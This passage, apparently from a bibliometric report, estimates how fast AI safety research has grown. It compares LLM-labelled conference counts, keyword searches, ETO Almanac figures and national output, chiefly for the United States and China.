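Silva and Oduro covered a wider range of conferences and tested their labels more thoroughly. Of their 69,290 papers, 76.5% come from machine learning conferences, 21.1% from language processing conferences and 2.5% from AI ethics conferences. They also collected papers from 2026 but excluded them because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

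They found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total), 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The ethics conferences have little effect on these figures. Without them, the 2025 share is still 6.4%.

DeepSeek models labelled the papers in two stages, the first lenient and the second stricter. The second-stage prompt ran to about 4,100 words and included worked examples of borderline cases. The second-stage model scored each paper that the first stage had kept as safety or ethics. A paper got 1 if the safety or ethics concern was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the main goal. Papers that scored 1 were excluded. The model could also flag a paper's class as wrong, but this did not change the class.

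To test the labels, Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma 4, an open model from a different family. At the first stage, Gemma and DeepSeek agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time (kappa 0.89). Gemma would have kept 12.5% of the corpus as safety or ethics, compared with DeepSeek's 12.1%.

Agreement was much weaker on how central the concern was. The models gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). Silva and Oduro attribute the low kappa to a known weakness of the measure. When one answer is much more common than the other, two raters will often agree by chance, and kappa falls sharply even if they rarely disagree. Here 77% of the papers passed. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79.

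That explanation is right as far as it goes, but the published numbers also point to a difference in strictness. Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.46 imply that the models would have agreed by chance on about 72% of papers:

$$\frac{0.85-0.46}{1-0.46} \approx 0.72$$

DeepSeek passed 77% of papers. Since chance agreement was 72%, Gemma must have passed about 91% (0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 = 0.72). The models disagreed on 15% of papers and their pass rates differed by about 14 percentage points, so almost all the disagreements must have been papers that DeepSeek removed and Gemma would have kept.

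These disagreements affect the total because they don't cancel out. If the second stage had removed nothing, Silva and Oduro would have counted 3,172 safety papers instead of 2,182, and the share for 2020–2025 would have been 4.6% instead of 3.1%. Gemma's total would probably lie between the two, but its pass rate for safety papers alone is unknown because the test mixed them with ethics papers.

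One of the two authors then read the papers on which the models disagreed. She agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases about how central the concern was, which supports the stricter count. She agreed with it in only 12 of 30 cases at the first stage. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept papers she would have dropped, such as those on statistical "bias", but a lenient first stage should produce errors of this kind.

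Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this check has limits. Only one person did it, so we can't tell how far another reader would have agreed with her. She looked only at papers on which the two models disagreed, so she did not examine any that both got wrong in the same way. Silva and Oduro call the judgement of centrality their weakest label and say this makes the confirmed counts less certain.

They also argue that the lenient first stage can't explain the rise, because the share before the second stage follows the same path, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher each year. That is good evidence that the share rose, but how many times over it grew still depends heavily on strictness. The strict share grew about thirteenfold, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Adding 1.5 points to both figures gives a lenient share that grew about fourfold, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

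### How far the two counts support each other

| Year | Three conferences | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The table combines 2021 and 2022 because Silva and Oduro give no separate totals for those years in their text. Subtracting the other years from their overall count leaves 126 safety papers out of 16,935. The two series never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, and the share more than doubled in both between 2023 and 2024.

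The totals match even more closely. Silva and Oduro's figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS add up to the three-conference total in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ from it by one paper in 2024. The largest gap is in 2021, when the three-conference count has 298 more papers, but that changes the year's share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Errors in the denominator are therefore not a serious concern here.

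However, both counts used DeepSeek models to assign the safety labels, and these models may share biases. If they tend to label any paper about how a chatbot behaves as safety research, both series will be too high by a similar amount, and comparing them will not reveal the error. The two counts also use almost the same list of safety topics. All 17 in the three-conference count are among Silva and Oduro's 19, and the other two are auditing and evaluations of harm and trustworthiness.

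The two counts also mostly classify the same abstracts, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus (40,885 of 69,290). Their close agreement shows that the result can be reproduced with similar tools and isn't due to one particular prompt. The labels could still be wrong, and researchers with a different idea of safety could get a different share.

The Gemma test is more independent because it used another family of models. But Gemma was given the same prompts, so the test checks only how the models applied the definition, not the definition itself. There is no comparison for 2026, and the 8.3% depends on one model's labels.

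### What keyword counts show

Keyword searches avoid any bias that the DeepSeek models share, but they have other problems. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main computational linguistics conferences for terms including "harm", "risk", "jailbreak" and words for particular dangers such as toxic language and misinformation. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%.

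This share is about twice Silva and Oduro's in 2025, and it grew by only a third in three years. Part of the reason is that the search covers subjects that the narrow definition treats as ethics or reliability, and many researchers were already working on those in 2022. False matches probably also raise the share, since "risk" in machine learning can simply mean a model's expected error. Chalkidis and Søgaard replaced some general terms with more specific ones after looking at the results, but they had too many papers to check by hand. They say their figures are meant to show broad trends rather than exact numbers.

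The longest keyword series comes from Stanford HAI, whose *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 responsible AI papers in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024 at six conferences: the three general ones, the broader AI conference AAAI, and two on ethics, AIES and FAccT. The 2026 edition kept these figures and added a count of 1,521 for 2025, up 19% from 2024. Within this total, Stanford HAI tracks security and safety separately. The shares in the table below are calculated from Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences.

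| Year | Responsible AI papers | Share | Security and safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

The number of security and safety papers almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, when the language model counts also jumped. But the conferences were growing quickly too, and these papers' share of the total stayed between 3% and 4.5% over the whole period. Stanford HAI likewise describes the share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences as flat since 2019, at around 8%.

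These results don't necessarily contradict the other counts. Safety work on highly capable models could have grown from almost nothing while older research on privacy, fairness and the robustness of image classifiers shrank as a share of papers, leaving the combined share roughly unchanged. Under the narrow definition, research on attacks also starts to count as safety when researchers switch from small vision models to language models.

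The keyword search, however, appears to miss many relevant papers. In 2025 it found 641 security and safety papers at six conferences, while the three-conference count found 744 at only three of those six, using a definition that is narrower in most respects. Some of the missing papers are probably in Stanford HAI's transparency category, where interpretability work would naturally fall. Others may use terms that the search does not include. The search matched only 67% of the 2025 papers at FAccT (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), although nearly all of them should concern responsible AI in some form.

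The results for individual conferences also change sharply from year to year. In Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, the responsible AI share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, but rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Quirks of the search are a likelier cause than research interests moving so far in opposite directions at two such similar conferences. The Stanford figures are a useful reminder that broader kinds of safety work were common well before 2023, but they are weak evidence on whether narrow safety research has grown.

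### Why the conference share is higher than the Almanac's

The Almanac implies that about 3% of AI research in 2019–2024 was about safety. ETO uses a broad definition, so it seems odd that a much narrower one gives a higher share, 6% or 8%, at the conferences.

The different years explain most of this. The Almanac's newest edition ends in 2024, before the conference share reached its highest levels. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 585 of 31,566 papers (1.9%) were about safety in 2019–2024. In Silva and Oduro's figures for 2020–2024, 900 of 49,130 were (1.8%). Over roughly the same years, the narrow definition therefore gives a smaller share than the broad one, as expected. The Almanac's 3% is also a six-year average, which hides recent change. At the three conferences, the share was 1.9% over the six years but 4.2% in 2024 alone.

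Even when the years match, the Almanac and the conferences cover different kinds of AI research. The Almanac's total includes many applied papers, such as studies that use a model to find tumours in scans or predict crop yields. These papers rarely count as safety research, and they usually go to journals in medicine or agriculture rather than to NeurIPS. The leading conferences concentrate on the methods and behaviour of AI systems, where safety questions come up more often.

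Stanford HAI's keyword counts give a rough idea of how much this matters, because its responsible AI category is closer in breadth to ETO's definition of safety. Responsible AI made up 10.6% of papers at the six conferences in 2020–2024. About one in seven of the 2025 entries concerned privacy, which ETO mostly excludes. Removing the same proportion from the 2020–2024 figure would leave about 9%. The share of papers on broadly defined safety may therefore be about three times as high at leading conferences as in AI research overall.

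Applied papers probably account for only part of that gap. Articles on AI in medicine make up about a tenth of the Almanac's AI total, and removing them all would raise safety's share only from 3.0% to 3.4%, even if none of them were safety papers. Removing applied papers would raise the share to 9% only if they made up about two-thirds of all AI articles and included no safety research. Some of the gap must have other causes, including the use of a keyword search for one count and a trained classifier for the other.

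The conference counts also cover far fewer papers. Even if the Almanac includes all 900 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted from 2020–2024, they make up less than 2% of its roughly 56,000 safety articles. So narrow safety research at the leading conferences could double without visibly changing the Almanac's share.

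## Has safety research grown faster than AI research as a whole?

Yes. By ETO's broad definition, AI safety research grew by about 33% a year between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by about 17%. As a result, safety's share of AI research nearly doubled, though it stayed small. Narrowly defined safety research at the leading conferences grew even faster, mostly after 2023. There is good evidence about who wrote the extra papers, but much less about why they wrote them.

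### Early keyword counts

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early attempt to measure the field's growth. They wrote a separate search for each of about a dozen topics and refined it in Scopus, a commercial database of scholarly literature, until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They then ran the same searches in Web of Science and Google Scholar. Their count covers 1985 to 2019 and shows a marked rise from 2015. Most of the growth was in explainability, while AI policy hardly existed as a research topic before 2018.

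Much of that rise probably came from work on explaining ordinary predictive models. The explainability search matched any record that contained "explainable" and a term such as "machine learning". Decision trees and fuzzy systems, two older techniques that are relatively easy to interpret, each appeared as a keyword about a thousand times. The search for work on corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down) was much stricter because it also required the word "risk". Juric and colleagues also note that some organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided not to publish most of their work.

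In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science. The search, which ended in November 2023, returned 2,666 papers, and they found 117 more by following citations from influential ones. After reading these papers, they kept 383. The yearly number of papers in this smaller set rose from 2016 onward, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning.

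In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and found 608 publications from 1995 to 20 June 2025.

| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1995–2016 | 14 |
| 2017 | 10 |
| 2018 | 19 |
| 2019 | 31 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 86 |
| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025 (to 20 June) | 120 |

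The number of publications was flat from 2021 to 2022, then roughly doubled in each of the next two years. But this search measures use of a name more than growth of the field. It found 445 publications from 2019 to 2024, less than 1% of the roughly 56,000 safety articles in ETO's Almanac for those years. Azmi and colleagues also describe the 608 publications as the "most cited". If the search returned more than 608, recent papers are underrepresented because they have had less time to collect citations.

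None of these three studies divides its count by the number of AI papers, so they can't show whether safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole.

### ETO's growth rates

ETO measured both. ETO found that AI safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, and ETO put the growth of all AI research at 121% over the same years. Growth of 315% means that output in 2022 was 4.15 times the output in 2017 (the original 100% plus another 315%). Spread evenly over five years, that is 33% a year:

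$$4.15^{1/5} \approx 1.33$$

Between 2017 and 2022, safety research grew by a factor of 4.15, while AI research as a whole grew by a factor of 2.21, or about 17% a year. Safety's share of AI research in 2022 was therefore 1.88 times its share in 2017. Safety's 315% growth also exceeded that of the three large subfields ETO compared, which were computer vision (121%), natural language processing (104%) and robotics (54%).

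For 2018–2023, ETO reported growth of 312%, again about 33% a year. It called this "a notable uptick relative to the longer-term trend" and described an especially big jump in 2023. That jump is hard to interpret because the growth rate was nearly the same for 2017–2022. Moving the window forward a year replaces the growth from 2017 to 2018 with the growth from 2022 to 2023, so either 2018 also had a big jump or ETO revised its earlier counts between editions. A revision is quite possible, since the underlying corpus changes with each update.

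Between 2019 and 2024, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all nine countries that appear in both ETO's list of leading countries on its *AI safety* page and its equivalent list for all AI research. If growth within each country was steady, safety output in the nine multiplied by about 2.6 and AI output by about 1.8, so safety's share of their AI research rose by a little over 40%. The newest edition doesn't include a worldwide growth rate for safety.

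That is a smaller gain than in 2017–2022, but missing addresses may distort it. Stanford HAI found that the country was unknown for 39% of AI publications in 2024, and it attributes this spike to changes in the data. Recent papers without an address are missing from the country tables, which lowers the growth rates there.

Estimates of AI research's growth vary by source. Stanford HAI, which counts only AI publications within computer science, found that these rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. That is growth of roughly 9% a year, with only 6.3% in the final year. If AI research grew that slowly, safety research outgrew it by more than ETO's figures suggest.

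### Why ETO still reported 2%

ETO stated in two successive editions that safety made up about 2% of AI research. That figure is an average over all six years, so it is compatible with a share that nearly doubled between the first year and the last. The table below illustrates this with yearly figures calculated from ETO's totals of 30,000 safety articles and 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, assuming that both grew at a steady rate. The yearly figures are not ETO's own counts.

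| Year | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |
| All six years | 30,000 | 1,200,000 | 2.5% |

Real growth was surely less even, so the share in any one year could differ from the table. But the 2022 share must be 1.88 times the 2017 share, however growth varied between those years.

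Successive editions also share five of their six years, so the average changes slowly. At these growth rates, it would rise by about 13% with each edition, from 2.5% for 2017–2022 to 2.8% and then 3.2% for 2019–2024. The Almanac's country tables imply 2.9% to 3.2% for that last period, which suggests that safety's share of AI research kept rising at a similar or slightly slower pace.

Actual yearly figures would be better than a calculation. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a free dataset, gives yearly article counts by country for AI and some of its subfields, but adding the countries together would count international collaborations more than once. Matching CSET's public labels for OpenAlex papers with their publication dates in OpenAlex would be a more direct way to calculate safety's share of AI papers each year. For now, only the conference counts show safety papers as a share of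 a known total for each year.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that safety's share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. If the share had stayed the same, the three conferences would have accepted about 136 safety papers in 2024 instead of 370. Azmi and colleagues' count more than doubled in the same year. They used a fixed phrase and no language model, so the jump can't be just a quirk of the model that labelled the conference papers.

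The most obvious cause is that language models gave researchers something new to study. Researchers couldn't study jailbreaks before chatbots existed, and it is hard to test whether a system deceives its users until it can hold a conversation. ETO found that research on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, or about 58% a year. The timing also fits. ICLR 2023 closed its submissions in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so 2024 was the first year in which researchers could write papers for all three conferences after its release. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as a topic in 2023, and work on tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

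This evidence is strong but indirect. A yearly count of safety papers about language models would make it more convincing, but the published summaries don't give one. Language models also explain the rise in safety's share only if researchers turned to the models' safety more readily than to their other properties. By ETO's broad definition, safety research has grown much more slowly than language model research.

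Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the established safety organisations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the papers' full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then used a language model to check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to one of these groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did. Connected papers account for 145 of the increase of 945 papers, or 15%.

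The post understates the decline when it describes the connected share as "slightly shrinking". About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection over the whole period, so the share fell from about a third in 2019–2025 to 16% in 2026. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

Other researchers added papers faster than the established organisations did, but those organisations did not shrink. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 620 full-time technical researchers in 2025, 28% more than the 484 that a 2022 model had predicted.

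These other researchers could be experienced machine learning researchers who changed subject, or doctoral students who started with safety. Someone could find out by looking up what each 2024 author had published before 2023, which would also help test whether they were doing new work or giving old work a new name.

The phrase "AI safety" spread only slightly faster than the work itself in the years before the jump, which suggests that researchers were not merely adopting a fashionable name. Azmi and colleagues' count of papers using the phrase rose by a factor of 4.5 both from 2017 to 2022 and from 2018 to 2023. ETO's count, which includes papers about safety whether or not they use the phrase, rose by factors of 4.15 and 4.12 over the same periods. From 2023 to 2024, the phrase count rose by a factor of 2.3 and the number of safety papers at the three conferences by a factor of 3.7. The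 comparison is rough because the phrase count began with only 10 papers in 2017 and covers different publications.

There is better evidence for a subtler kind of relabelling. When researchers apply their existing methods to language models, their papers move from reliability to safety under the narrow definition. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers, which includes both categories, fell slightly as a share of conference papers between 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in narrow safety research probably replaced older work on related problems.

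It is unlikely that all of the growth in safety research came from papers that would otherwise have been about reliability. Adversarial robustness, safeguards and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) are the topics closest to older security research. Together they account for 783 of the 2,328 safety papers in 2019–2026, or about a third. Even if all of those would otherwise have been reliability papers, the other two-thirds would remain.

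Authors might also add a sentence about safety to the abstract of a paper on another topic. If this kind of framing caused much of the rise, the average score for how central safety was to each paper in the three-conference count should have fallen after 2023. The data is public, so anyone could check this.

The evidence on funding is limited. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the count, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of those with available texts. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Direct grants from these funders can explain only a small part of the growth, although the search covered only part of each paper's acknowledgements. Grants may also contribute indirectly, for example by paying for a fellowship where a student learns the subject before publishing elsewhere.

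None of these studies measures public attention to AI, which rose at about the same time as language models spread. A general rise in concern about AI should have increased research on privacy and fairness too, but the share of responsible AI papers did not go up, which is some evidence against attention as a separate cause. However, much of the public debate in 2023 was about the dangers of advanced AI, and this could have drawn researchers to the narrow topics without affecting the rest.

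The best-supported explanation is that researchers had new systems to study. The arrival of outsiders fits this explanation, because a university group with no connection to a safety organisation could test a chatbot as soon as the public could use it.

### Does AI-assisted writing inflate the trend?

Researchers can now produce papers faster with AI tools, so publication counts may rise without a matching rise in research. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools.

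AI research appears to be affected more than most subjects. 闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while total arXiv submissions roughly doubled. Some of the AI submissions are "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several, raising the publication count without any additional research.

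A share is less vulnerable than a count. If AI tools multiply the number of safety papers by *a* and the number of all AI papers by *b*, then

$$\text{observed share} = \text{share without AI tools} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

Suppose safety papers would make up 3% of AI papers without the tools. If the tools increase both counts by half, the share stays at 3%. If they increase AI papers by half but safety papers by 80%, the share rises to 3.6% (3% × 1.8 ÷ 1.5).

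Safety papers could well benefit more than average. Some experiments on chatbots are easy to automate because they need only text prompts and paid access to a model, and essays on policy or strategy need no experiments. But much other AI research now consists of prompting language models too. No study in this literature has measured *a* and *b* separately, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

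Essays are unlikely to affect the conference counts much, because only 34 of the 2,328 safety papers were on policy, governance, strategy or forecasting. They could matter more in counts that include preprints, although arXiv now restricts some of them. According to The Decoder, arXiv tightened its moderation of review and position papers in computer science after a surge in AI-generated articles, but did not do the same for ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.

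AI-assisted writing is a poor explanation for the jump between 2023 and 2024, because most of arXiv's recent surge came later. Submissions across arXiv doubled over the eight years before September 2024, while safety papers at the three conferences almost quadrupled in one year. AI writing tools could have contributed more to the rise in safety's share of papers from 4.2% in 2024 to 8.3% in 2026. To account for all of it, they would have had to increase the number of accepted safety papers about twice as much as the number of accepted papers overall, which would also have required reviewers to accept the extra papers.

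AI tools may also affect how papers are worded. If they tend to add terms such as "robust" or "trustworthy" to abstracts, keyword searches will find more safety papers even if the research is the same. ETO's classifier could make similar mistakes, since most of the rules behind it check for particular words. Researchers could test this by comparing how often keyword searches and the classifier label papers as safety before and after 2023, using papers with the same subject and methods.

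## Which countries produce AI safety research?

The United States produces more English-language AI safety research than any other country. ETO counts 11,829 U.S. articles for 2019–2024, about 1.75 times China's 6,772. But Chinese output grew much faster, and the two countries may have been nearly level by 2024. These figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and there is no good estimate of how much safety research appears only in Chinese.

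### The leading countries

ETO lists the ten countries with the most safety articles. It uses whole counting, so an article with American and Chinese authors is counted in both countries' rows.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 (30%) |
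| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 (16%) |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 (5%) |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 (6%) |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 (2%) |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 (4%) |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 (4%) |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 | 99 or fewer |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 | 100 (2%) |
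| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 | 99 or fewer |

Output drops steeply after the top two countries. China has more than two and a half times as many articles as Germany, while Germany, the United Kingdom and India have similar numbers.

Comparing countries by citations per article puts those whose output surged recently at a disadvantage, because their articles have had less time to collect citations. ETO's count of top-cited articles mostly avoids this problem because it takes the most-cited tenth from each publication year. In the United States, 13.9% of safety articles are top-cited (1,643 of 11,829), almost the same as China's 13.5% (916 of 6,772). The United States therefore leads in top-cited research almost entirely because it publishes more articles.

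India's low average is harder to explain by age, since only 4.3% of its safety articles are top-cited. Australia has the highest rate among the ten countries, at 19%. Singapore's rate is similar. It has too few safety articles to make the list, but 165 of them are top-cited, which is at least 18%.

ETO advises against using the Almanac to judge which countries are "ahead" in a technology, because published research is only one kind of activity.

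### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

China is well ahead of the United States in AI research as a whole. ETO credits it with 25% of all AI articles in 2019–2024, against 14% for the United States, and with 33% of top-cited AI articles, against 24%. The table below compares the two sets of figures for the nine countries in the top ten for both. The last two columns are calculated from ETO's counts and growth rates.

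| Country | AI articles | Rank in AI | Rank in safety | Safety's share of AI articles | Change in that share, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 459,932 | 1 | 2 | 1.5% | × 2.1 |
| United States | 261,681 | 2 | 1 | 4.5% | × 1.2 |
| India | 186,797 | 3 | 5 | 1.2% | × 5.1 |
| United Kingdom | 77,219 | 4 | 4 | 3.2% | × 1.5 |
| Germany | 66,723 | 5 | 3 | 3.9% | × 1.7 |
| Japan | 57,389 | 6 | 10 | 1.6% | × 2.0 |
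| Canada | 44,181 | 8 | 6 | 3.4% | × 1.7 |
| Italy | 42,216 | 9 | 9 | 2.5% | × 1.6 |
| France | 40,424 | 10 | 8 | 2.9% | × 1.9 |

An American AI article is about three times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety. South Korea ranks seventh in AI research but is not among the top ten in safety, so safety must make up less than 2% of its AI articles. Australia ranks seventh in safety but is not among the top ten in AI research, so safety must make up at least 2.9% of its AI articles.

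China's low share partly reflects what its researchers work on. ETO found that between 2017 and 2022 they focused more than Americans on robotics and especially computer vision, while Americans had a slight lead in natural language processing. The two countries' safety shares moved closer together between 2019 and 2024, as China's roughly doubled while the American share, which started much higher, rose by about a quarter.

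A separate count confirms that China leads in AI research overall. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex data and fractional counting. China's share of AI publications rose from 20.6% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 18.5% to 12.0% and India's rose from 8.4% to 9.8%. These shares add up to 100% across all countries, so articles without an address do not lower them as they do in the Almanac. However, China's share in the same series dropped from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, and changes in the database probably explain part of such a large drop.

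### Why the reported American share halved

ETO's three editions seem to show the United States rapidly losing its place in safety research.

| Edition | US share | China's share | Europe's share | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited | Europe's share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 15% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 18% | 17% |
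| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | Not stated | 30% | 16% | Not stated |

Each edition covers six years and shares five of them with the previous edition, so a fall of nine or ten percentage points from one edition to the next would be very unusual.

In its post on the 2018–2023 edition, ETO described the first fall as small, writing that American authors had "dropped a couple percentage points relative to European authors" among top-cited articles and that the difference might not be meaningful. But in ETO's published figures, the gap between the United States and Europe in top-cited articles shrank from 43 points (58% versus 15%) to 27. ETO may have compared the new figures with recalculated ones for the earlier period instead of those it first published. In that case, most of the published fall came from revised data. The remark could also be a mistake.

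Multiplying each share by the world total gives a rough number of American articles.

| Edition | World total | American articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | About 12,000 | About 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 13,500 | About 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 11,829 | 6,772 |

ETO's count of American safety articles fell by about 1,700 between its last two editions. The newer edition drops 2018 and adds 2024. Without revisions, the count could have fallen only if American researchers published far fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. ETO reports that American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, which rules that out. So ETO must have removed some American articles from the count or lost the information that they were American.

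The American share fell from 40% to 30% because the world total rose by half while the American count rose by about 12%, close to the 11% a year implied by the 66% growth rate. Few of the added articles had a known American author.

Some of the decline in the American share is probably real. If American output grew by 11% a year and world output by 33%, the rate ETO reported for its two earlier editions, the American share would fall from 40% to 28% over two years, accounting for about 12 of the 19 points. The real decline was probably smaller, because missing addresses in recent years make American growth look slower than it was.

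Those missing addresses appear to be a bigger problem for safety than for AI research as a whole. The ten leading countries' safety articles total 31,796, or 57% of the world total, even with joint articles counted more than once, compared with 70% for AI research. More than 24,000 safety articles therefore list no author from a top-ten country. Japan, in tenth place, has 931 articles, so even if every lower-ranked country matched it, at least 26 more would be needed to account for the rest. National output usually falls well below the tenth country's level before the 36th, so thousands of these articles, perhaps more than 10,000, probably have no country recorded.

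Safety's share of AI research also suggests that a large group of safety articles list no address, and that many of these are by authors from the leading countries. Safety makes up 2.5% of AI articles from the nine countries in both top tens, but about 4.2% of all other AI articles, which is nearly the American level. Missing addresses are a better explanation for this gap than smaller research countries, which are unlikely, taken together, to devote that large a share of their AI research to safety.

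American AI research as a whole shows no comparable loss. The number of American AI articles rose from about 216,000 in the 2017–2022 edition (18% of 1.2 million) to 261,681 in the newest. But the number of top-cited American AI articles stayed at about 43,000, even though the top-cited group as a whole grew by half. Safety papers and highly cited AI papers probably both come disproportionately from leading conferences and preprint repositories. If ETO lost address data from those sources, that would explain both the loss of American safety papers and the flat top-cited count. The published figures are not detailed enough to confirm this.

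### The ratio between the United States and China

The ratio of American to Chinese articles is safer to use than either country's share because it doesn't depend on the world total, which includes an unknown number of articles without an address. Suppose a third of all safety articles have no known country, and this affects every country equally. Counting only articles with a known country would then raise the American share from 21% to about 31% and the Chinese share from 12% to 18%, but the ratio would still be 1.75.

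This works only if the two countries lost addresses at similar rates, and the United States may have lost more. At the newest edition's growth rates, the 13,500 American articles in the 2018–2023 edition would have grown to about 14,900 in the next one, but ETO reported 21% fewer. China's 5,400 would have grown to about 7,300, but ETO reported 8% fewer. Without these shortfalls, the ratio of American to Chinese articles would have been about 2.0.

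Whole counting also brings the ratio closer to 1, because every joint article adds one to both countries' totals. If a fifth of the Chinese articles had American co-authors and each country got half the credit for them, the ratio would rise from 1.75 to 1.83.

The ratio has fallen across editions too, from about 3.3 in 2017–2022 to 2.5 in 2018–2023 and 1.75 in 2019–2024. Real change explains more of this decline. Projecting the newest edition's figures backwards at its own growth rates gives ratios of about 2.6 for 2017–2022 and 2.1 for 2018–2023. Well over half of the decline is therefore consistent with China's output growing faster, and the rest may come from revised data.

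### Output in 2024

China gained on the United States between 2019 and 2024, which a six-year total doesn't show. Based on ETO's growth rates, American output in 2024 was 1.66 times its 2019 level and Chinese output was 4.65 times its 2019 level. The ratio of American to Chinese output in 2024 was therefore 36% of what it had been in 2019 (1.66 ÷ 4.65).

Estimating the number of articles in each year requires an assumption about how growth was spread. If a country's output grew by the same factor *r* every year and *T* is its six-year total, its output in 2019 was

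$$a = \frac{T(r-1)}{r^6-1}$$

For China, *r* is the fifth root of 4.65, or about 1.36. With *T* at 6,772, this gives about 460 articles in 2019 and 2,130 in 2024. The table applies the same calculation to the five largest producers. All of these figures are estimates that assume smooth growth, not ETO's yearly counts.

| Country | 2019 (calculated) | 2024 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,510 | 2,500 |
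| China | 460 | 2,130 |
| India | 65 | 1,020 |
| Germany | 270 | 640 |
| United Kingdom | 270 | 590 |

On these figures, the United States published 3.3 times as many safety articles as China in 2019 but only 1.2 times as many in 2024. If each country's output kept growing at its 2019–2024 rate, China would have published slightly more than the United States in 2025.

The result depends on the assumed pattern of growth. If each country had added the same number of articles every year, the 2024 ratio would be 1.3. If most of the growth came in 2024, China would have been ahead that year. Missing addresses could make the gap look too small, since they seem to have excluded more American articles than Chinese ones. The calculation is good evidence that the two countries were much closer in 2024 than over the six years as a whole, but not that China has overtaken the United States.

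India's growth of 1,481% is so high partly because it started from only about 65 safety articles. Even so, India probably passed both Germany and the United Kingdom in 2023. Its AI research as a whole only tripled between 2019 and 2024, so that overall growth explains only a small part of the rise in safety articles.

### How much Chinese research is missing?

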